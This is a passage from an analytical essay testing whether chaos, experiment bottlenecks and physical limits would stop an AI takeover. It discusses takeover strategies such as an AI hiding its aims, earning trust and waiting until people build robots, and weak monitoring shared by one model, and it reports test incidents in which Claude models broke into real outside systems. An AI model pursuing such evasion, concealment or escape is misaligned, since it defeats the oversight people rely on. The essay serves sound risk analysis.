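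5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

which is larger than a post's radius, so the player no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next post at all. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing better. Someone who can measure only to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball at the fourth bounce. A millionfold improvement in measurement thus buys fewer than nine extra bounces.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions.

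This may well be right about any one person. But Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not, and for many purposes statistics are enough. If one person in ten thousand answers a fraudulent message, someone who sends a million messages can expect about a hundred answers, and will almost certainly get between 70 and 130, without needing to know who will answer. Chaos in the brain would therefore be an obstacle to a plan that depended on how a particular general would react on a particular day, but would hardly affect a plan that needed a few hundred helpers from anywhere in the world.

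Another reply is that the argument proves too much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, observes that people have achieved a great deal despite also living among chaotic systems. To show that a superintelligence could do little more, the sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Before 2025, a sceptic could have cited decades of expert work to support this claim about hurricanes.

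### Does long-range strategy pay?

A more practical version of the argument does not require strict chaos. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields. They distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term strategy, such as running a country. Others can judge short-term work when it is finished, but it may take years to see whether a strategy worked. They argue that the advantage of a better mind shrinks as plans get longer, because events become less predictable with time, and that beyond some point the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

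As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's cognitive test scores from army entrance exams. Heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and mayors scored 0.6 above. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, although the company heads earned about three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on the ability these tests measure, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top one in a thousand.

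The data are limited evidence of what a more intelligent leader could achieve. People become mayors and company heads partly through charm, family and luck, so the scores better reflect how societies choose their leaders. They also cover only the human range of intelligence. Similarly, a study of amateur chess players might find that tournament organisers were not the best players, but we could not use it to judge how well the chess engine Stockfish plays.

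Barak and Edelman's other main point, which is stronger, is that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have short-term AI systems to help them. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both firms would have AI to do engineering and analysis, so those skills would not give the AI-run firm an advantage. Short-term systems could also help people write software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would close many of the routes intruders now use. People might also be able to follow an AI adviser's explanation of a plan they could never have devised, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

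This would not prevent an AI from taking over in short steps. Breaking into a server, earning money and designing a weapon are all short-term tasks by Barak and Edelman's definition. An AI would not need a ten-year strategy if it were better at such tasks than the AI systems loyal to people, and chaos would not prevent that. A commenter on the essay noted that an AI has to find only one long-range plan that works, whereas the title implies that no such plan exists. Barak and Edelman say that their claims are not proven and that they only consider them more likely true than false.

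### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger concedes that some people are very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They keep the ball away from the round posts, where its path is chaotic. In the forum discussion *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one participant said that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. Others suggested moving the ball with a magnet, or opening the machine and changing the score.

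Feedback can keep even a chaotic path under control. Suppose that a player could observe the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow fivefold before the next correction, to half a millimetre, and then shrink again. It would never get any larger, whether the ball bounced 12 times or 12,000. In general, if the player makes a correction every τ units of time and each one reduces the error to δ, the largest error is

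δe^(λτ)

The result depends on how quickly the player can react, and the length of the game does not appear in the formula. Controllers in experimental fusion reactors rely on fast feedback, not cleverness, to hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within a fraction of a second.

A planner can also choose plans that succeed in many different futures. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. If every step must work the first time, the chance of success is

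0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If the planner can retry each failed step once, each step has a 96 per cent chance of success and the whole plan succeeds about 66 per cent of the time, even though the planner is no better at predicting. Plans that depend on a long series of exact predictions do work poorly in a chaotic world, as Barak and Edelman argue, so a good strategist would avoid them.

Steering requires the player to stay in contact with the ball, however, because an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to 6 centimetres after four bounces without a correction. In the forum discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter added that other people are steering too. If they check and correct their own affairs quickly enough, they can undo small interference using much less intelligence than it took to plan it. For example, a bank that reconciles its accounts every night can notice that money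 is missing without understanding the fraud.

Another commenter there argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push can have large effects, but this is true only for someone who knows the system precisely enough to choose the push. Some pushes also die out. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today from researchers who study chaos, argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because friction between air molecules would damp out so small a disturbance.

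### What the limits exclude

A takeover plan that depended on the weather on a particular day next year, or on foreseeing one person's every decision for months, would be a gamble for any planner. A plan to break a sound cipher by trying every key would fail. These limits are good reasons to reject stories in which a superintelligence works out the whole course of history in advance and never needs to make further observations.

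But takeover does not require any of these things. The earlier argument from a universal limit assumes that no strategy can bring about X and that every strategy needs X. When X is an exact long-range forecast, the first premise is true but the second is false. Cortés could not forecast the weather a week ahead, and he did not foresee the epidemic that helped him. The AI copies in Karnofsky's story need no more foresight than an ordinary business has.

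Chaos would still make a takeover harder. An AI that cannot calculate everything beforehand has to try things, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. This takes time, and each attempt gives people another chance to notice.

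## Obstacles that cost time and resources

Learning by trial and error takes time and usually requires laboratories, factories, electricity, chips and help from other people. An AI could in principle obtain all of these, so needing them does not make takeover impossible. But a sceptic can argue that obtaining them would take so long that greater intelligence would hardly help, or that people would notice and stop the AI before it was ready.

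### Four lists and what their authors conclude

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard. Living cells work at their own pace, so experiments on them take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly does not think simulations solve the problem, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. People still have to check them against reality to learn whether the omission matters. He concludes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but not instantly.

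Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, lists similar obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where more pilots help little once the planes run out. He says progress also depends on the speed of the outside world, the available data, how unpredictable a system is, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even so, he expects biology to advance only about ten times as fast as it otherwise would, making 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could make a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He expects as much as a tenfold gain because a few discoveries drive most of biology,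 and scientists often make them later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between better AI methods, the products that use them and people's adoption of those products, and finds speed limits at each stage. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Their main precedent is electricity. In the newsletter's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan recounts that factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine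 with an electric generator gained little, and that it took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the new source of power. He adds that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, applies this reasoning to takeover. He argues that experiments regularly surprise even the smartest people, so progress often depends less on brainpower than on the time and resources needed to gain experience. He also points out that physicists such as Enrico Fermi helped win the Second World War but gained little political power, because only governments could supply the resources their ideas required.

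Amodei's list overlaps heavily with the others, but he takes the possibility of takeover much more seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses who can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to try. This is consistent with his earlier essay, because a country that made ten years of progress in weapons every year would soon outclass its neighbours, even if it could never make a hundred.

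### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why adding processors to a computer helps less than people hope. Some of the work cannot be divided among them, and that part takes as long as before. If p is the share of the time that goes on work that can be hurried, and s is how many times faster that work becomes, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that a project takes people ten years, of which they spend seven thinking and three waiting for experiments, so p is 0.7. If an AI thinks ten times as fast, the seven years shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 years, a speed-up of about 2.7. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, the project takes 3.07 years. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the three years of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

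In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace whole fleets. If AI can address only 30 per cent of what holds aviation back, even a perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times faster (1/0.7). In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman makes the same argument about research, where legal agreements, hiring and peer review can each take months or years.

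Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers merge, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year before. The formula gives a doubling if, for example, AI does three quarters of the work three times as fast. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

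### Whose 30 per cent?

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the law, without naming it, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. Still, a shopper in a hurry could buy enough for a month, or send the list ahead and collect the bags at the door.

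The ten-year project may allow something similar. Suppose that the three years of waiting consist of six half-year experiments, which the team runs one after another because each result suggests what to try next. A better planner might work out which questions will matter whatever the early results are, and run the experiments in two batches of three. The waiting would then fall to one year. With thought a hundred times as fast, the project would take 1.07 years, which is about nine times as fast as before and well above the supposed limit of 3.3. Amdahl's law still holds for the new plan, but the 30 per cent figure was measured on the way people work and need not apply to other ways of working.

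Economists have a more general formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. If K is the amount of experimentation, L the amount of thinking and ρ a measure of how easily one replaces the other, output is

Y = (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −1, this is exactly Amdahl's law for the ten-year project, and unlimited thinking multiplies output by at most 3.3. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling rises to about 20, and if ρ is zero or more, there is no ceiling. So a sceptic needs to know ρ as well as the 30 per cent figure. Some sceptics take ρ from studies of the wider economy and apply it to AI research, but the forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this gives only a weak starting estimate.

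A better plan may not exist. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before it, six half-year experiments still take three years. A participant in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That is a good objection to calling the bottlenecks permanent, but Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, and his estimate is of how long that will take.

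### When thinking has replaced experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but they describe several ways to wait less. A clever reasoner may find that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It may run many rough tests at once, or combine several into one and separate the results afterwards. It may build faster equipment, such as a bacterium that makes a whole range of drugs so that a laboratory does not have to synthesise each one. Or it may build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

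The Human Genome Project shows how people can reduce a bottleneck. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. But the total gain was modest, since finishing a fifteen-year project in thirteen years is a speed-up of only about 1.15 times. The scientists also needed the earlier years to develop the methods that made the last two so productive.

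Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Software is cheap to change, so engineers release programs that don't quite work and then fix them. A probe is very expensive to replace, so engineers think much harder before launch and fit it with general-purpose instruments for experiments they haven't thought of yet. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people run as many experiments as they do partly because experiments are cheap, and that people could often manage with fewer.

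That conclusion is right, but space engineers do a great deal of testing too. NASA once planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007. It launched in 2021, after years of testing on the ground, and worked where no repair crew could reach it. In 2018 one of those tests shook screws loose from the cover of its sunshield. Careless thinking does cause other failures. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric, a mistake that a more careful mind would have caught without a test. Probes also travel through a vacuum under laws of motion that physicists have known for centuries, whereas nobody understands a living cell nearly as well.

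Einstein is their most impressive case. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. He corrected the figure in 1915 by developing his theory further, before astronomers had managed to measure the effect. But he also checked the new theory against an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He needed no new experiment because astronomers had already found the oddity in observations going back more than a century.

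Building for every possibility gets harder as the number of open questions grows. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the GPS satellites carried one clock setting that accounted for Einstein's theory and one that did not. Covering both answers is easy when there is only one open question. Ten independent yes-or-no questions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases, and a device that works in all of them may be impossible to build.

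In recent results, too, better thinking has worked best where people already know the rules or have collected the data. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Mathematicians can check every step of a proof without waiting for an experiment. The AI hurricane models gained their extra day of accuracy from existing records, but they still perform poorly where measurements are scarce.

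Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the cars' slow progress largely to the need for safety at each step. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, researchers who expect much faster progress reply that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, and infer that the cars took so long because they learned inefficiently from data. The comparison leaves out the 16 years teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, but it does show that nothing about the world itself requires learning to drive to take 20 years.

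Readers of Understanding AI had a similar argument with Lee, who held that somebody must build and test a new rocket because any simulation rests on simplifying assumptions. One reader answered that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time. They can do this because earlier engineers tested steel and concrete and learned from buildings that failed. The reader's stronger point was that a hostile AI could outmanoeuvre people even if it needed some tests, as long as it needed few enough.

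How much this helps an AI depends on the route it takes. Attempts to break into a computer, deceive an employee or earn money produce results within minutes or weeks. Designing new life forms is much slower. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess", which Lee quotes, is that a superintelligence would take less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA. Their examples do not support that speed, and even Amodei, who expects a great deal from AI, expects comparable progress in biology to take years. The need for experiments is therefore a serious objection to the scenario of a sudden takeover by self-replicating factories, but it hardly affects Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs earn money and hire helpers.

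### Factories, chips and people

The Manhattan Project is often cited to show that ideas can do little without factories. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the project's cost, according to a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein cited in The Korea Times. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

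But the 4 per cent share of the cost understates the influence on the result. The project paid for several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. It also dropped the gas centrifuge, which engineers later developed into a method that uses a small fraction of the electricity used by the gaseous diffusion plant in Tennessee. Better knowledge could have made the plants much cheaper, but the project would still have needed a plant and thousands of people to build and run it.

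Lee also wrote in an earlier article, quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that car factories could switch to making robots, much as factories switched to weapons in wartime. Until there were enough robots, superintelligences could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. This is physically possible, but it would be about as hard to hide as a national war effort, so an AI could do it only if people welcomed it or could no longer refuse.

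An AI's owners may well welcome an expansion of its computing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, partly because chip factories already existed and could easily switch to new designs. The Korea Times reports that four American companies expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments this year. Chips and power are a real obstacle to an AI that has to obtain them secretly, but not to one whose owners are buying them as fast as they can.

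Some of the other obstacles restrain only those who respect them. Amodei says that an AI that shared our values would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster, but that for one without those values "we're back to talking about risks". Clinical trials take years largely because doctors must show that a drug helps people and doesn't harm them, and someone making a poison doesn't have to show either. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise concede, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Their example of factories that took 40 years to rearrange is therefore good evidence about how soon AI will transform the economy, but weak evidence about how soon AI could damage it.

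### Does delay protect anyone?

In The Technium, Kelly welcomes slow progress because it "gives us time (decades)" to reprogram AIs whose performance we dislike. But time helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts on it. A three-year plan will still succeed if people need two and a half years to discover it and another year to agree on a response.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting access to the most capable models gains a few months at most, because freely available ones soon catch up. They want governments to use that time to strengthen defences, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has done little of this so far. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a rapid acceleration driven by AI would bring many large problems at once,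 leaving institutions no time for the long deliberation or slow trial and error they are used to.

A more basic problem for the sceptic is that an AI could wait. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes that a sufficiently capable AI would avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. It could do useful work, earn trust and leave people to build the data centres and robots for their own reasons. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes a natural point for it to stop waiting. She calls AI self-sufficient when it controls enough factories, mines and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour. If people are building towards that point anyway, an AI that can wait does not need to overcome these obstacles quickly.

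Waiting is risky for an AI, however. Developers often replace their models within months, and a successor might have different aims or expose the plan. A longer wait also gives people more chances to catch the AI. If they have a 20 per cent chance of catching it each year, the probability that it stays hidden for five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, that probability rises to about 90 per cent. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on how well people can recognise a dangerous AI while it is behaving well.

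It also depends on how much of the work still involves people. In September 2026, Narayanan predicted that even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify, people would still be needed for the loosely defined work in between. He called this bottleneck "essential for remaining in control", since it gives people regular opportunities to see what AI systems are doing. He warned that a closed loop in which AI develops better AI could remove those opportunities, and suggested regulating such loops directly. A company that automates the last human step to save time would lose one of its chances to notice a problem.

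## How lists come to be wrong

A list of obstacles can contain a false entry, an obstacle that is absent or weaker than believed. For example, if a company automates the last human step in its research, any entry that relies on people watching that step becomes out of date. A list can also leave out a strategy that its writers never considered (an omitted route), or treat obstacles as separate when a single event or ability would remove several at once (a common cause). Most of the evidence about these mistakes comes from fields other than AI, where people could later check whether a list was right.

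### A car that will not start

Engineers often diagram what could go wrong with a machine as a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when whole branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many delays came from each branch. One group of 93 students saw the complete tree, and another 55 saw one of two versions with three branches removed. The instructions warned that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility.

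Students who saw the complete diagram gave 7.8 of the 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to the starting system, ignition and mischief together. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have given about 46.8 to "all other problems", but they gave only 14. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these results:

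| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the complete diagram gave 38.1 per cent of delays to the three branches in question. Those who saw the diagram without these branches assigned 15.5 points more to "all other problems", which is about 41 per cent of the missing share. The equivalent figure for the students was only 16 per cent. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing, even though they repaired the machine in the diagram for a living.

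In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. Similarly, someone who reads about three ways an AI might cause extinction may conclude that extinction by any means is unlikely. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. So a sceptic who lists slow experiments, slow deliveries and slow construction as three obstacles may sound more convincing than one who lists delay once, even if both have the same facts in mind.

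Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of this shortfall. Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested in 1988 that people may file a missing problem under a branch they can see. Someone who sees no ignition branch could reasonably count a dead spark plug as an engine problem without having overlooked anything. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others: that people judge by the causes that come to mind, and that they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. All three explanations accept that the shortfall occurs. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust completely.

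The experiments don't show that most lists leave out a lot, because Fischhoff and colleagues deliberately removed large branches. Someone who lists causes in good faith will try to include the largest ones first. Mechanics know which those are because they have seen thousands of cars that would not start. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so people who list obstacles to one have much less to go on.

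### Why spelling things out changes the estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation, called support theory, in 1994. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is how strongly the evidence seems to a person to support description A, and s(B) is the same for its rival B, then the person's probability for A is

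P(A rather than B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge something to be more likely when its description spells out what it includes. In one study, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73 per cent. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect among doctors in 1995. They described a woman with abdominal pain and asked some doctors to judge the probability of two diagnoses and "none of the above". These doctors gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. Other doctors saw the same list with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list, so they should also have added up to 50 per cent, but they added up to 69.

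An obstacle list describes in detail how an AI's plan could fail but includes little about how it could succeed. A reader who sees equal support for both outcomes will think failure 50 per cent likely. If a reminder of five familiar obstacles then triples the support the reader sees for failure, the reader will put it at 75 per cent without having learned anything new.

The same bias can help the pessimists' case. The story of the fictional AI Sable describes a successful takeover in great detail, which may make takeover seem more likely to readers than the evidence warrants. Slovic and colleagues describe something similar in the 1970s debate over genetic engineering. Leading researchers drew attention to some remote risks, other people imagined worse ones, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people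 sometimes gave a category a lower probability after reading untypical examples of it, so a list of far-fetched plots could make takeover seem less likely than no list at all.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Omissions have also misled scientists who had good evidence and plenty of time. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. This reasoning is sound only if the right theory is among the ones they thought of, and in the history of science it often was not. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material,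 although his evidence fitted that idea too.

The route-by-route argument against takeover has the same weakness, because it also depends on having considered every alternative. Stanford's critics reply that science has changed. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, and their best theories have survived this enormous growth in testing. This may be a good defence of modern chemistry, but obstacle lists have had far less scrutiny.

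One difference between the two cases helps the sceptic more. Heredity works somehow, so if every known theory of it is false, some unknown theory must be true. But if every known strategy for takeover fails, there may be no strategy that works.

### The joke phrase and the clock

Cryptographers recently solved a puzzle after searchers had neglected the right answer for years. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures that rely on elliptic curves, equations whose constants somebody has to choose. The US standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves in 2000. The designers computed one constant of each curve by scrambling a number called a seed, to reassure users that nobody had picked the constants to create a secret weakness. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation,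 and some people suspected a backdoor.

The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He remembered that the seeds came from a scrambled joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact words, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to a nonprofit (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*). Volunteers then searched harder. One group set out to find the text behind one particular seed and announced its plan on an Ethereum research forum, in *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*.

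There was no text. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model, without hints, how the seeds had been made, and that it found the answer in under half an hour. The model set the joke aside and assumed that the programmer had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It compared 34 variants with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which is what one common generator would produce and had a one in 5,810 chance of being a coincidence. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting values. All ten were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

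Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a home computer can try every possible starting time once somebody thinks of the clock and the right generator, whereas the number of possible jokes has no such limit. The searchers already had enough computing power but were using it to test the wrong idea.

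This example has some weaknesses as evidence about obstacle lists. The searchers never claimed to have ruled out every other explanation, and they had a sensible reason to follow the memory of someone who had been there. The answer was also easy for people to understand, since the generator was a standard part of a common programming language. But this makes the example more useful in one respect. The omitted route was something any programmer of the time could have used, although people often picture such routes as too strange for a human to imagine.

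The discovery also confirmed what most specialists had believed about the curves themselves. Critics had described a way in which the NSA could have hidden a weakness if it had been free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each, it would have had far fewer choices:

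63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

That is too few for the trick to work. Nobody has yet explained why only about half of the usable seeds appear in the published standard. But the cryptographers who trusted the curves were right, even though nobody knew where the seeds came from.

### Barriers that were missing or weak

Developers test whether their models can break into computers, and they want to keep those tests isolated from real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which that isolation failed. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. But the misconfiguration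 alone would have proved a sceptic wrong, before the models did anything, if the sceptic had listed "the AI has no access to the internet" as an obstacle to harm during those tests.

The incidents are evidence that a competent company can be mistaken about a safeguard it set up itself and could have checked, but not that an AI could escape from a properly sealed computer, since the models did not defeat a barrier. Obstacle lists usually describe safeguards as their designers intended them, so the sceptic also needs a reason to think that someone has built and maintained them that way.

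A barrier can also be real but weaker than experts believe. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were independent, the probability of all seven missing would be 1 in 128. The errors were probably not independent, because all seven engineers were judging the same clay, but when experts are likely to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

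In 1976 the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed as its reservoir filled for the first time. A congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that came up during construction. About one new dam in 300 failed during the first filling, according to Slovic and colleagues, yet engineers typically did not calculate the probability.

Cryptographers have a better way to find weak barriers. They invite people to attack a scheme before anyone depends on it. One such scheme was HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened it. No production system was affected. Governments could test some obstacles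 to takeover in a similar way, for example by hiring people to try to get dangerous material out of a biological laboratory. A test of whether an AI could obtain human labour on a large scale is much harder to design.

### One fire and five cooling systems

The nuclear industry relies almost exclusively on fault trees and event trees to assess risk, according to *Can We Trust PSA?*. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts turn the trees into logical formulas, find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause a disaster, and calculate their probabilities. *Can We Trust PSA?* reports that this standard calculation gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases, apart from any errors caused by incomplete trees.

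If a reactor has five emergency cooling systems, each of which fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. In 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, because the builders had not kept their electrical cables apart. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of each system's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. If q is the chance that any one system fails, the chance that all n fail is about

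βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, two systems both fail about once in 925 cases, and five systems all fail about once in 1,000. The last three systems add almost no safety, and the risk that all five fail is ten million times what it would be if they failed independently.

A long list of obstacles can be misleading because a single cause can weaken several of them at once. Suppose the list includes limited access to computers, monitoring by the developer and the need for human helpers. A developer that completely trusted its AI might give it all the computers it wanted, monitor it less and assign it staff who followed its instructions. A company might also use copies of one model to write its security software, watch its other AI systems and check requests from its staff. A hidden fault in that model would then weaken all three defences.

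An AI's strategies can also share a cause of failure. Most secret plans would fail together if people discovered the AI's aims while they could still switch it off. So a pessimist who counts ten routes to takeover as ten independent chances of success makes the same mistake as an engineer who counts five cooling systems as five independent defences.

The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used these methods to estimate the chance of a core meltdown. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, an official review panel, wrote that it was "certain" the study had understated its margins of error but could not tell by how much. The panel also held that nobody can make such trees complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts have to give good reasons for thinking that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. Defenders of an obstacle list could reasonably be held to the same standard, which is demanding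 but does not require them to name every possible strategy.

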